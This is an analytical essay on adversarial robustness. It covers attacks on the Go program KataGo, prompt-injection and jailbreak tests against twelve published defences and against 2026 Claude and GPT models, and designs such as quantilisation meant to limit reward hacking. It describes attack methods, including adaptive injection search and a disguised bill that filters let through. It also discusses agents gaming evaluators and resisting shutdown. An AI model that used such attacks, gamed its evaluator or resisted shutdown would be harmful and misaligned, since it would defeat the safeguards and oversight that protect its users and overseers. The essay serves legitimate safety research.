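A more capable AI system can be much harder to break but still breakable. It makes fewer mistakes for an attacker to find and should recognize more tricks, so many people have hoped that robustness would come with capability, without special effort. But an attacker needs only one mistake, and better AI also helps attackers look for it. Researchers have tested this hope on Go programs, image classifiers and language models. Some of their experiments test whether any attack works, and others measure how much effort a working attack takes.

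### A superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. It looks ahead before each move, and when it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and read the output, but they couldn't inspect the network. Their program played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

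The first attacker Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. They then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won over 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and its training took less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of games.

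Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. Human experts learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than people at Go, while language models of the time were still worse than people at many tasks. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, so it can't use the invisible changes that fool image classifiers. KataGo had also trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win, and looking ahead should have let it catch some of its network's errors. In Go, there is no necessary trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since perfect play would provide both.

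### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of the practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions that contained rings. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the attacker against the retrained KataGo. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. They also trained an attacker that won 91% of games with an unrelated method, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the practice games, but the May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games to another ring attack, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

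Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version of the same idea. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time. But a fresh attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, learned another ring attack and won 81% of games after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. The ring attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but people can easily counter all of them once they know the trick. KataGo seemed to learn a defence against each variety without learning the general idea.

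KataGo's weakness might also have come from its type of network. Convolutional networks analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so they might handle a ring that spans most of it poorly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players. A retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games, and even the original attacker, which had never played such a program, won 2.5% of games.

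That left self-play as the likely cause. Training a program only against a copy of itself does little to make it explore strategies that neither copy uses. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results with a network that alternates between the two designs, which cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games from the original attack, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also done well against old attacks.

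The repairs did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo examined more positions per move. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's own summary of the repairs. Each row shows one attacker's results as that number of positions increases.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
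| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97% (4,096 positions) | 72% (10 million) |
| December 2023, after practice with rings | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |

The last row somewhat overstates the strength of the defence, because a different attacker still beat the same version in 42% of games at 65,536 positions. That attacker had used 26% as much computing as the defender, far more than the 5% in the table. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. They concluded that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, if somebody could find new attacks with less computing.

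### Image classifiers

By early 2023, researchers had spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from attack. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compared the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The best ordinary accuracy was 91.0%. The best guaranteed accuracy against an attacker was 77.8% for extremely small changes to a photograph and 54.6% for changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see. An ordinary classifier had scored 62% in 2012.

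The classifier with this guarantee also identified only 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, which undefended classifiers had achieved four years earlier. Greater capability helped, as deeper networks and more training data both raised robust accuracy. But robust accuracy was a decade behind ordinary accuracy, and it covered only one narrow kind of attack.

### Twelve defences for language models

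Defences for language models have looked much stronger in their developers' tests than under more thorough attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some reworded the prompt to keep the model on its task, and some trained the model on known attacks. Others filtered the model's inputs or outputs, or ran a hidden test that a hijacked model would fail. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

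Nasr and colleagues used known kinds of attack. In their main method, a language model proposes an attack, a program runs it on the defended system and scores the result, and the model then revises the most promising attempts. Like the ambulance search, this kind of attack can exploit flaws in its own scoring. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

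One of the 12 defences, Spotlighting, adds markers to the prompt to help the model distinguish its user's instructions from text that a stranger may have written. Nasr and colleagues tested it with four models on about 80 benchmark tasks in which an AI agent reads emails, messages or travel listings. The fixed attack was a template included in the benchmark. The adaptive attack had up to 800 attempts at each task.

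| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The adaptive attack succeeded on nearly every task against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, with or without Spotlighting. On the fixed test, the same model looked safe without Spotlighting and almost perfect with it. The fixed test's template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so that test couldn't show whether Spotlighting helped. The adaptive results suggest that it did, although the search varies a good deal between runs.

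Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with \$20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people attacked models with and without defences. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%. The group had an advantage, because hundreds of people attacked each scenario and the search had only one run. Still, a developer who had tested only with the automated search would have missed the vulnerabilities in nearly a third of these scenarios.

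The study tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so it gave attackers generous resources, but most attacks did not need them. When the search succeeded, it typically took 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence. Information about the defence also helped. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different, secret request and raises the alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The search beat MELON on 76% of tasks without a description of this method and on 95% with one.

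Testing a defence against many attackers isn't enough if nobody tunes them to that defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents trained by trial and error, each against 432 versions of one attack that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers were mostly different for each defence, so a developer who chose the attackers that had done best against someone else's system would have overestimated the robustness of their own.

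### What a cheap attack can do

Real attackers may know much less than those in Nasr and colleagues' study. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what an attacker could do if it didn't know which defence was in place and saw only how often each attempt succeeded. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studied the earlier attempts, guessed why they had failed and wrote a new one. It did this only six times for each target. The table shows the results for four of the ten defences, all protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

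| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent does | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The filters look for text that reads like an instruction, so they can miss attacks that don't. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attack was an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number on it. PIGuard removed nothing from it. Attacks worked best when users asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. PIGuard let through 54% of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17% when the user had spelled out every detail, although the first figure is based on only four different requests.

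Protection also made agents less useful. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI removed harmless text too, which made agents fail between a quarter and a half of the ordinary tasks they would otherwise have completed. Designs that limit the agent's actions resisted attacks better than filters did. CaMeL, the most effective of these designs, also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

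The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time against GPT-4o mini but 4.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attack almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, even with no defence. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much more capable model than GPT-4o mini, also resisted most fixed attacks without a defence. Adding PIGuard stopped the rest, but cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place, more often than the fixed attack had without it.

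### The models of 2026

Developers have made their newest models much more resistant to prompt injection. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute tried attacks on several Claude models in 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed close to zero even after 100 attempts.

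Progress since then has been less even. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents, though it had the best score so far on one of Gray Swan's tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on coding tasks, adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

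Gray Swan's newer benchmark allows a comparison between companies. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Fable 5. A rough calculation turns these into a cost. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, and a share $P$ of attacks succeed within 15 attempts, then an attacker needs

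$$n = \frac{15 \ln 2}{-\ln(1-P)}$$

attempts for an even chance of success.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 515 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 395 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 366 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 184 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 171 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 47 |

By this measure, a successful attack on Opus 5 takes nearly three times as many attempts as one on Opus 4.8 and 11 times as many as one on GPT-5.6 Sol. The true number of attempts could be higher if no attack works in some scenarios. It could also be much lower, because the benchmark used a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, and an attacker who tuned new ones to Opus 5 would probably succeed more often.

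Attempts can also take very little effort. Somebody who hides instructions on a popular web page gets another attempt, without further work, each time an agent reads it. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 visits by agents would give the attacker about 20 successes.

Anthropic has added safeguards outside the model for this reason. In 129 scenarios where Opus 5 used a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded when one program scanned what the model read and another checked risky actions before the model took them. This is strong evidence of improvement, but with only 129 scenarios, it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

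Safeguards may also be interfering less with honest users. Fable's classifiers block high-risk requests about hacking and most requests about biology research, and an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the company has reduced the interference without weakening the protection, which the filters in *AutoDojo* could not do.

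### Do size and reasoning time help?

FAR AI suggested in 2023 that researchers should measure how quickly robustness improves as models grow and compare that with how quickly capability improves. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between the two will widen with every generation. FAR AI knew of no law describing these relative rates at the time, and the results for 2026 models can't establish one, because developers changed the training data, training methods and safeguards along with model size. Nobody can tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from size.

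Capability doesn't fully explain the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model, yet attacks on it succeeded ten times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which is smaller and cheaper than Opus 5, did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but better in the browser, where 0.93% of attacks succeeded against it without safeguards. These differences are easier to explain by what each company trained its models to resist than by how capable the models are.

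A more capable model can also have new weaknesses. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's published tests of these models, found that resistance to prompt injection had improved again. But Mythos 5.1 was relatively willing to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. Many of the attacks that worked for Nasr and colleagues made such claims by posing as an official procedure that the agent had to follow.

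Extra reasoning time has had mixed results. It clearly helped KataGo, and helped most after KataGo's network had learned to resist some attacks. Searching further ahead helps less when the network misjudges the positions reached, because the search relies on those judgements. FAR AI drew the same conclusion from the original attack, which beat KataGo at every practical amount of search.

A contest held by Nasr and colleagues provides a small test of whether reasoning makes a language model harder to exploit. In five of the tasks, people attacked an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash both with and without a reasoning step before it acted. Reasoning lowered the share of submissions that succeeded in two tasks, in one case from 29% to 11%, and raised it in the other three, in one case from 3% to 13%. The individual figures are unreliable because different people may have attacked the two versions,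 but they show no sign of a large, general benefit. A model that has accepted a false premise can reason carefully and still do what the attacker wants.

### Better models for attackers

Attackers also gain from progress in AI. The attack in *AutoDojo* needed only a rented language model and a few attempts. It succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o mini agent, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier automated methods given the same number of attempts. Ma and colleagues expect the attack to improve as language models do.

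Their measurements give only weak support for that prediction. Against PIGuard, attacks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 28.0% of the time, versus 26.2% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9% for the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Increasing the number of attempts from 6 to 12 raised Gemini's rate to 30.8%. Telling the attacking model why each attempt had failed made it less successful, because it then focused on getting past the filter and wrote attacks that the agent ignored. In this experiment, at least, the attack method mattered more than the strength of the model using it.

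The evidence from ordinary hacking is much stronger, although it concerns computer networks and not AI models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026. No model could solve the institute's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending, a task the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Performance kept rising with the computing budget up to the limit of the test, so attackers with more money could expect to do better.

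The skills that find flaws in a neural network should help to find flaws in the software around an AI model, including its filters and permissions. Defenders can use the same skills. Mozilla, for example, has used successive Claude models to find and fix bugs in Firefox, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Flaws in neural networks are harder to repair than software bugs, which developers can fix once they understand them. As the repairs to KataGo showed, training a network against one example of a flaw may leave the rest of the flaw in place.

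### FAR AI's three cases

In 2023 FAR AI gave a 20% chance that somebody would solve robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the whole economy), a 45% chance that the solution would come afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never come. By "solved" it meant that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system would meet this standard even if attackers could always cheat it out of 10% in a trade, or could divert most of its resources for a while.

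FAR AI thought an early solution could come from either a sudden insight or gradual progress alongside capability. No sudden insight has made KataGo or the 12 language-model defences robust. Gradual progress has been faster than results up to 2023 suggested, and the best example is the fall from 18% to 0.1% between two Claude models. But a 2% attack success rate within 15 attempts still falls well short of FAR AI's standard wherever one success would be catastrophic and attackers can try thousands of times.

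There may also be little time left for robustness to improve gradually. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If research keeps accelerating, transformative AI could arrive while attack rates are still falling.

The same acceleration makes a late solution more plausible. FAR AI expected companies to spend far more on robustness once much of the economy depended on AI, and expected AI to do part of the research. Automated research could help find enough new attacks to train against, the step that held back Tseng and colleagues. FAR AI cited cryptography as a precedent. People broke one another's codes for centuries, and the American standard cipher of the 1970s was broken in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, has withstood every practical attack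 since. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request, as they do of a successful cipher. If a solution came late, developers would be relying on exploitable AI helpers while they trained the first transformative systems.

The argument that robustness will never be solved is that better AI helps attackers and defenders about equally. If so, the systems of 2040 would resist the attacks of 2020 but fail against new ones. The history of Go programs and of published language-model defences fits this very well so far. The argument also predicts falling success rates for a fixed set of attacks, so those aren't evidence against it. Better evidence would be that the effort needed to find new attacks grows faster than attackers' resources. KataGo gave a hint of this after nine rounds of training. When it searched deeply, one new attacker's win rate stayed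 at 4%, however long the attacker trained. Unlike modern ciphers, the language models of 2026 haven't yet faced years of determined attack.

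## Can a useful system avoid searching for its own weaknesses?

The developers who repaired KataGo were trying to make a program withstand a search for its flaws. Some researchers think that developers create much of this work themselves, by building one part of a system to search for high scores and then needing an evaluator that never gives a high score by mistake. If nothing in the system searched for such mistakes, an evaluator with a few errors might be good enough, just as a route planner's map with a few errors is good enough for an honest driver.

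### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky turned this idea into a design rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should build an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only later how to guard the switch. If the AI isn't ready to use the internet, they should try to build one that wouldn't go online even if somebody connected it.

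Yudkowsky argues that designers are responsible for everything their program computes. If they seal an AI in a computer and it starts looking for a way out, they are relying on having thought of every exit, even if it finds none. The AI may consider exits no person has imagined. Yudkowsky compares this design to a toaster with an element that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it.

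The rule still allows barriers. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, though its operators don't expect it to. Yudkowsky would likewise keep an unfinished AI off the internet. If the AI then tried to get online, its designers should be astonished and look for the failed assumption.

Nobody knows how to follow the rule in general. A robot can't fetch coffee once it's switched off, so a capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to stay switched on. A robot rewarded for having an off-switch has a reason to keep the switch but stop people from pressing it, and one rewarded for shutting down whenever people want it to has a reason to keep them from ever wanting that. It's also hard to build a robot that never thinks about the switch, because an accurate model of the world would tend to include one. Arbital calls implementing the rule a major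 open problem.

### Two schoolchildren

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker used the principle to argue against a common plan for advanced AI, in which an agent proposes actions, an evaluator scores them, and developers train the agent to care about getting the highest score. They thought such an agent would look for inputs that fool the evaluator, however good its developers' intentions were.

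They imagined a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care above all about doing what she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well. As long as she is cleverer than he is, the two versions of the boy act alike.

As the boy who cares about her judgement grows up, he learns how she judges. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans a little higher when they take the boy near the gym, so he spends more time there and less on his work. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he might find a string of meaningless scribbles that would make her rate a plan at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about hard work has no use for the scribbles, because they wouldn't get his homework done.

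Both boys can use scores. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is still trying to have fun. But someone whose only aim was to find the most fun-sounding plan would choose a miserable afternoon if it sounded the most fun.

Turner didn't think a better evaluator would solve the problem. An evaluator for a task as simple as picking five flowers seemed to him just as easy to fool as one for human values, if a very capable agent could do anything in the world to raise its score. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against an agent of similar ability, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter.

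Wei Dai worried that an AI that gives up maximising would lose to a competitor that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every possible plan must also protect its own judgement against the worst of them, while a sensible agent would save that effort by not generating those plans.

### Does the error only move?

Shah asked what the alternative was, and why it would be less risky. Somebody has to give the second boy his values, and could get them slightly wrong. If he learns to value difficulty instead of hard work, he may enrol in increasingly hard courses and get increasingly bad grades. Similarly, developers who want an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The AI might then learn to value pictures of diamonds, and later use all its abilities to make them.

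Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection. If an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the programmer will see the AI exploiting a loophole, while the AI is making what it takes to be diamonds. The AI has no internal conflict, but only because the person who would object is outside it. Byrnes thought Turner was actually arguing against simple, unchanging evaluators that have to judge an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and revised the essay.

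Turner accepted that an agent with good values can make terrible mistakes. A commenter imagined the hard-working boy reading about brain surgery and asking a friend to operate on him to cure his distraction. The operation kills him. Turner agreed that the boy had made the same kind of error by overrating a plan, but said he hadn't been looking for such an error and would have wanted to avoid it. Turner also thought that values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. If one person obsessed with diamonds preferred pink stones and another preferred white, both would still make diamonds.

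Shah replied that an evaluator can be imperfect too, as long as the agent can't find the remaining errors. The evaluator could inspect the agent's reasoning and training history as well as its finished plans. He also didn't think that considering only two or three plans, as people do, would make an agent safe, because something must already have selected those few. Dai pointed to people who reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies without trying to fool themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to think as much as the society does, and would then have as many chances to go wrong.

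Turner's argument is strongest on the range of inputs an evaluator must judge correctly. If a finished agent is trying to please an evaluator, the evaluator must be right about every plan the agent can think of, even after the agent becomes more capable. An evaluator used only in training has to be right about what the agent does in training, which is much less. But training is also a search, and the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera learned to do so in training. The two boys also behave alike while their mother is cleverer than they are, so she can't easily tell which one she has raised. Turner gave a good reason not to build an agent that aims at high scores, but admitted having no way to get the benefits of search without its risks.

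### Choosing from the top 1%

Designers who can't avoid using a search can weaken it. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this, called quantilisation, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016.

A quantiliser starts with a distribution $\gamma$ of actions that its designers trust, such as the plans people would write, weighted by how likely people are to write them. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top share $q$. Let $Q$ be the resulting distribution. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, so for any harm $c(x) \ge 0$,

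$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{\gamma(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of picking a plan at random from the trusted distribution. The bound holds even for harms that nobody thought to measure.

Suppose the city's managers write ambulance plans whose predicted response times are normally distributed, with a mean of 8.7 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.2 minutes. One plan in 100,000 delays the logging of calls, perhaps because of careless drafting, and the scorer ranks it above all the others.

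| How the city picks a plan | Chance of a plan that delays logging | Average prediction if the plan logs calls promptly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 1 in 100,000 | 8.70 minutes |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 8.35 minutes |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.17 minutes |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 8.03 minutes |
| The best of a million | Over 99.99% | 7.73 minutes |

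Choosing a plan at random from the top 1% gives the city over half the improvement it could hope for from the best of a million, and the chosen plan is harmful only one time in a thousand. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee against unknown harms achieves a higher expected score.

A simpler rule would accept any plan that scores above some threshold, but a plan to build a maximiser to do the work might easily pass. A quantiliser would rarely choose such a plan because people rarely propose one.

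The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If 1% of people's plans are harmful and those plans get the highest scores, every plan in the top 1% is harmful. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behaviour anyway. People may forget to include some failures in a reward, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The reward then covers the common mistakes, and people rarely make the ones it omits. This assumption is reasonable for driving or office work, but weaker for tasks that no one has done before.

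Quantilisers also have trouble with repeated decisions. Suppose that a trader makes a reckless bet on one day in 1,000, independently of other days, and that five such days in a row would crash a market. The chance of a crash in any five days is one in $10^{15}$. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% each morning could make the bet on one day in ten, which would raise that chance to one in 100,000. The risk would then be ten billion times the original, although each day's choice raises the chance of a bet by no more than the permitted factor of 100. Picking one plan for all five days from the top 1% would limit the increase in the risk of a crash to a factor of 100.

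Critics have also questioned whether a safe quantiliser can do much. One pointed out that it is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimiser that can only use strategies short enough to write in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. For the top 1%, that is fewer than seven bits, while choosing the best of a million takes about 20. If researchers would find a cure once in a trillion tries, a top-1% quantiliser would find it at most once in ten billion tries. A smaller $q$ would make the cure more likely, but could make unlikely disasters more likely by the same factor.

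### What does it mean to stay close?

Developers already use a KL penalty to keep language models near a trusted distribution, but a model can stay close by this measure and still make rare outputs much more likely. In the heavy-tailed example of Kwa and colleagues, a model produced outputs with a reward above 1,000 in one case in 100 instead of one in a million. Those outputs became 10,000 times as likely, yet the model's KL divergence from the trusted distribution was less than 0.1 nats. A top-1% quantiliser has a much larger divergence, 4.6 nats, but it is much safer against a rare disaster because it can't make anything more than 100 times as likely.

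Sriraman and Block (2026) analysed a nearly identical rule for language models in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The model writes $N$ answers, and the program returns one at random from the best $N/M$ of them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the reward model and the true preference disagree about pairs of typical answers. For ordinary best-of-$N$, the part of the loss that comes from exploiting the reward model can grow roughly as $N\varepsilon$. For the modified rule, it stays at about $M\varepsilon$, however large $N$ is. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 50$, this part of the loss is about 0.05 for the modified rule, whereas at $N = 1{,}000$ the bound for the ordinary method reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

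The loss here is measured in win rate, the share of comparisons with another answer that the chosen answer wins. A disastrous answer therefore counts the same as one slightly worse than its rival. The result is useful for a writing assistant, but Taylor's bound is more relevant to rare catastrophes. Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-$N$ wherever they can choose a suitable $N$, because it does about as well there.

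Other methods favor high-scoring candidates without always picking the top one. Soft best-of-$N$ picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. At $\beta = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and at very large $\beta$ the method always picks the top scorer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The best settings of $\beta$ added 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very small $\beta$ lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for every kind of error in the scores, so a designer needs to know something about the errors to choose $\beta$ well.

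*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) randomizes the number of candidates, which comes provably close to the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. But KL divergence is a weak safeguard against rare disasters, so this method is too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. This can stop a search from choosing strange answers, as long as the program that measures strangeness doesn't miss them.

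### Copying people

Imitation removes the search for a high score altogether, since training only rewards a model for doing what people did. But it guarantees less safety than it seems to. Suppose people make a disastrous decision once in a million times, and a model decides as they would in all but one case in 1,000. The model's disaster rate could be as high as about one in 1,000. A quantiliser multiplies the original small risk, while an imperfect copy adds a new risk that may be much larger. A test of average accuracy would hardly show how many of the copy's errors are disastrous.

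Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to extend imitation beyond what one person can do, by repeatedly training a new model on the combined answers of several copies of the old one. If each answer depends on ten others and a single error among them makes it wrong, an error rate of one in a million could grow to about one in ten after five rounds, unless somebody finds and removes errors along the way. But if developers check the answers by training the model to get good marks from a judge, they reintroduce the search for weaknesses.

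Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues doubt that human behaviour is safe for an AI to copy. A person's wish to survive or occasional dishonesty does limited damage, but the same traits could be dangerous in an AI that runs as thousands of copies and shares information among them far faster than people can.

### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI could become extremely capable without becoming one general agent. He expected people to get what they want from many separate services, such as translation, engineering design and medical advice. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services could act as agents within a task. Others could develop new services, so AI could still speed up its own progress.

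Strong optimisation can make such a system more predictable. A translation program trained to be fast and accurate has no computing time left for plans about anything else. Drexler's bounds also limit what the generator can propose, as the rules of chess limit a chess engine to legal moves.

The bounds apply to each service separately, so they can fail when somebody combines services. One service may write plans, another predict their results, and a third carry them out. Even if each service keeps to its own limits, a short program that passes work between them can search for the plan with the best predicted result, as in the ambulance example. The combination is only safe if somebody limits how many plans it may try and what it may do with the plan it selects.

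An agent that works against one of the services causes a similar problem. If a service checks software for flaws and a coding agent can submit its work without limit, the agent can keep revising until the checker misses a flaw. Drexler's design limits time and resources, which can restrict the number of attempts, but it doesn't make the checker more robust.

The AI products of 2026 resemble his picture in some ways. A coding agent usually receives a job, works on it and stops. But the same general model may also plan a holiday or run a shop, so most of the bounds come from the software around the model. Whoever controls that software can loosen them.

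### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the bounds into the model itself. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions, but wouldn't act. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories.

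Several features are meant to keep the AI from having goals. It learns from fixed data, and its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. It keeps no memory of events from one question to the next. It treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not necessarily that it is true. To avoid self-fulfilling prophecies, users can ask what would happen in a world where the AI didn't exist.

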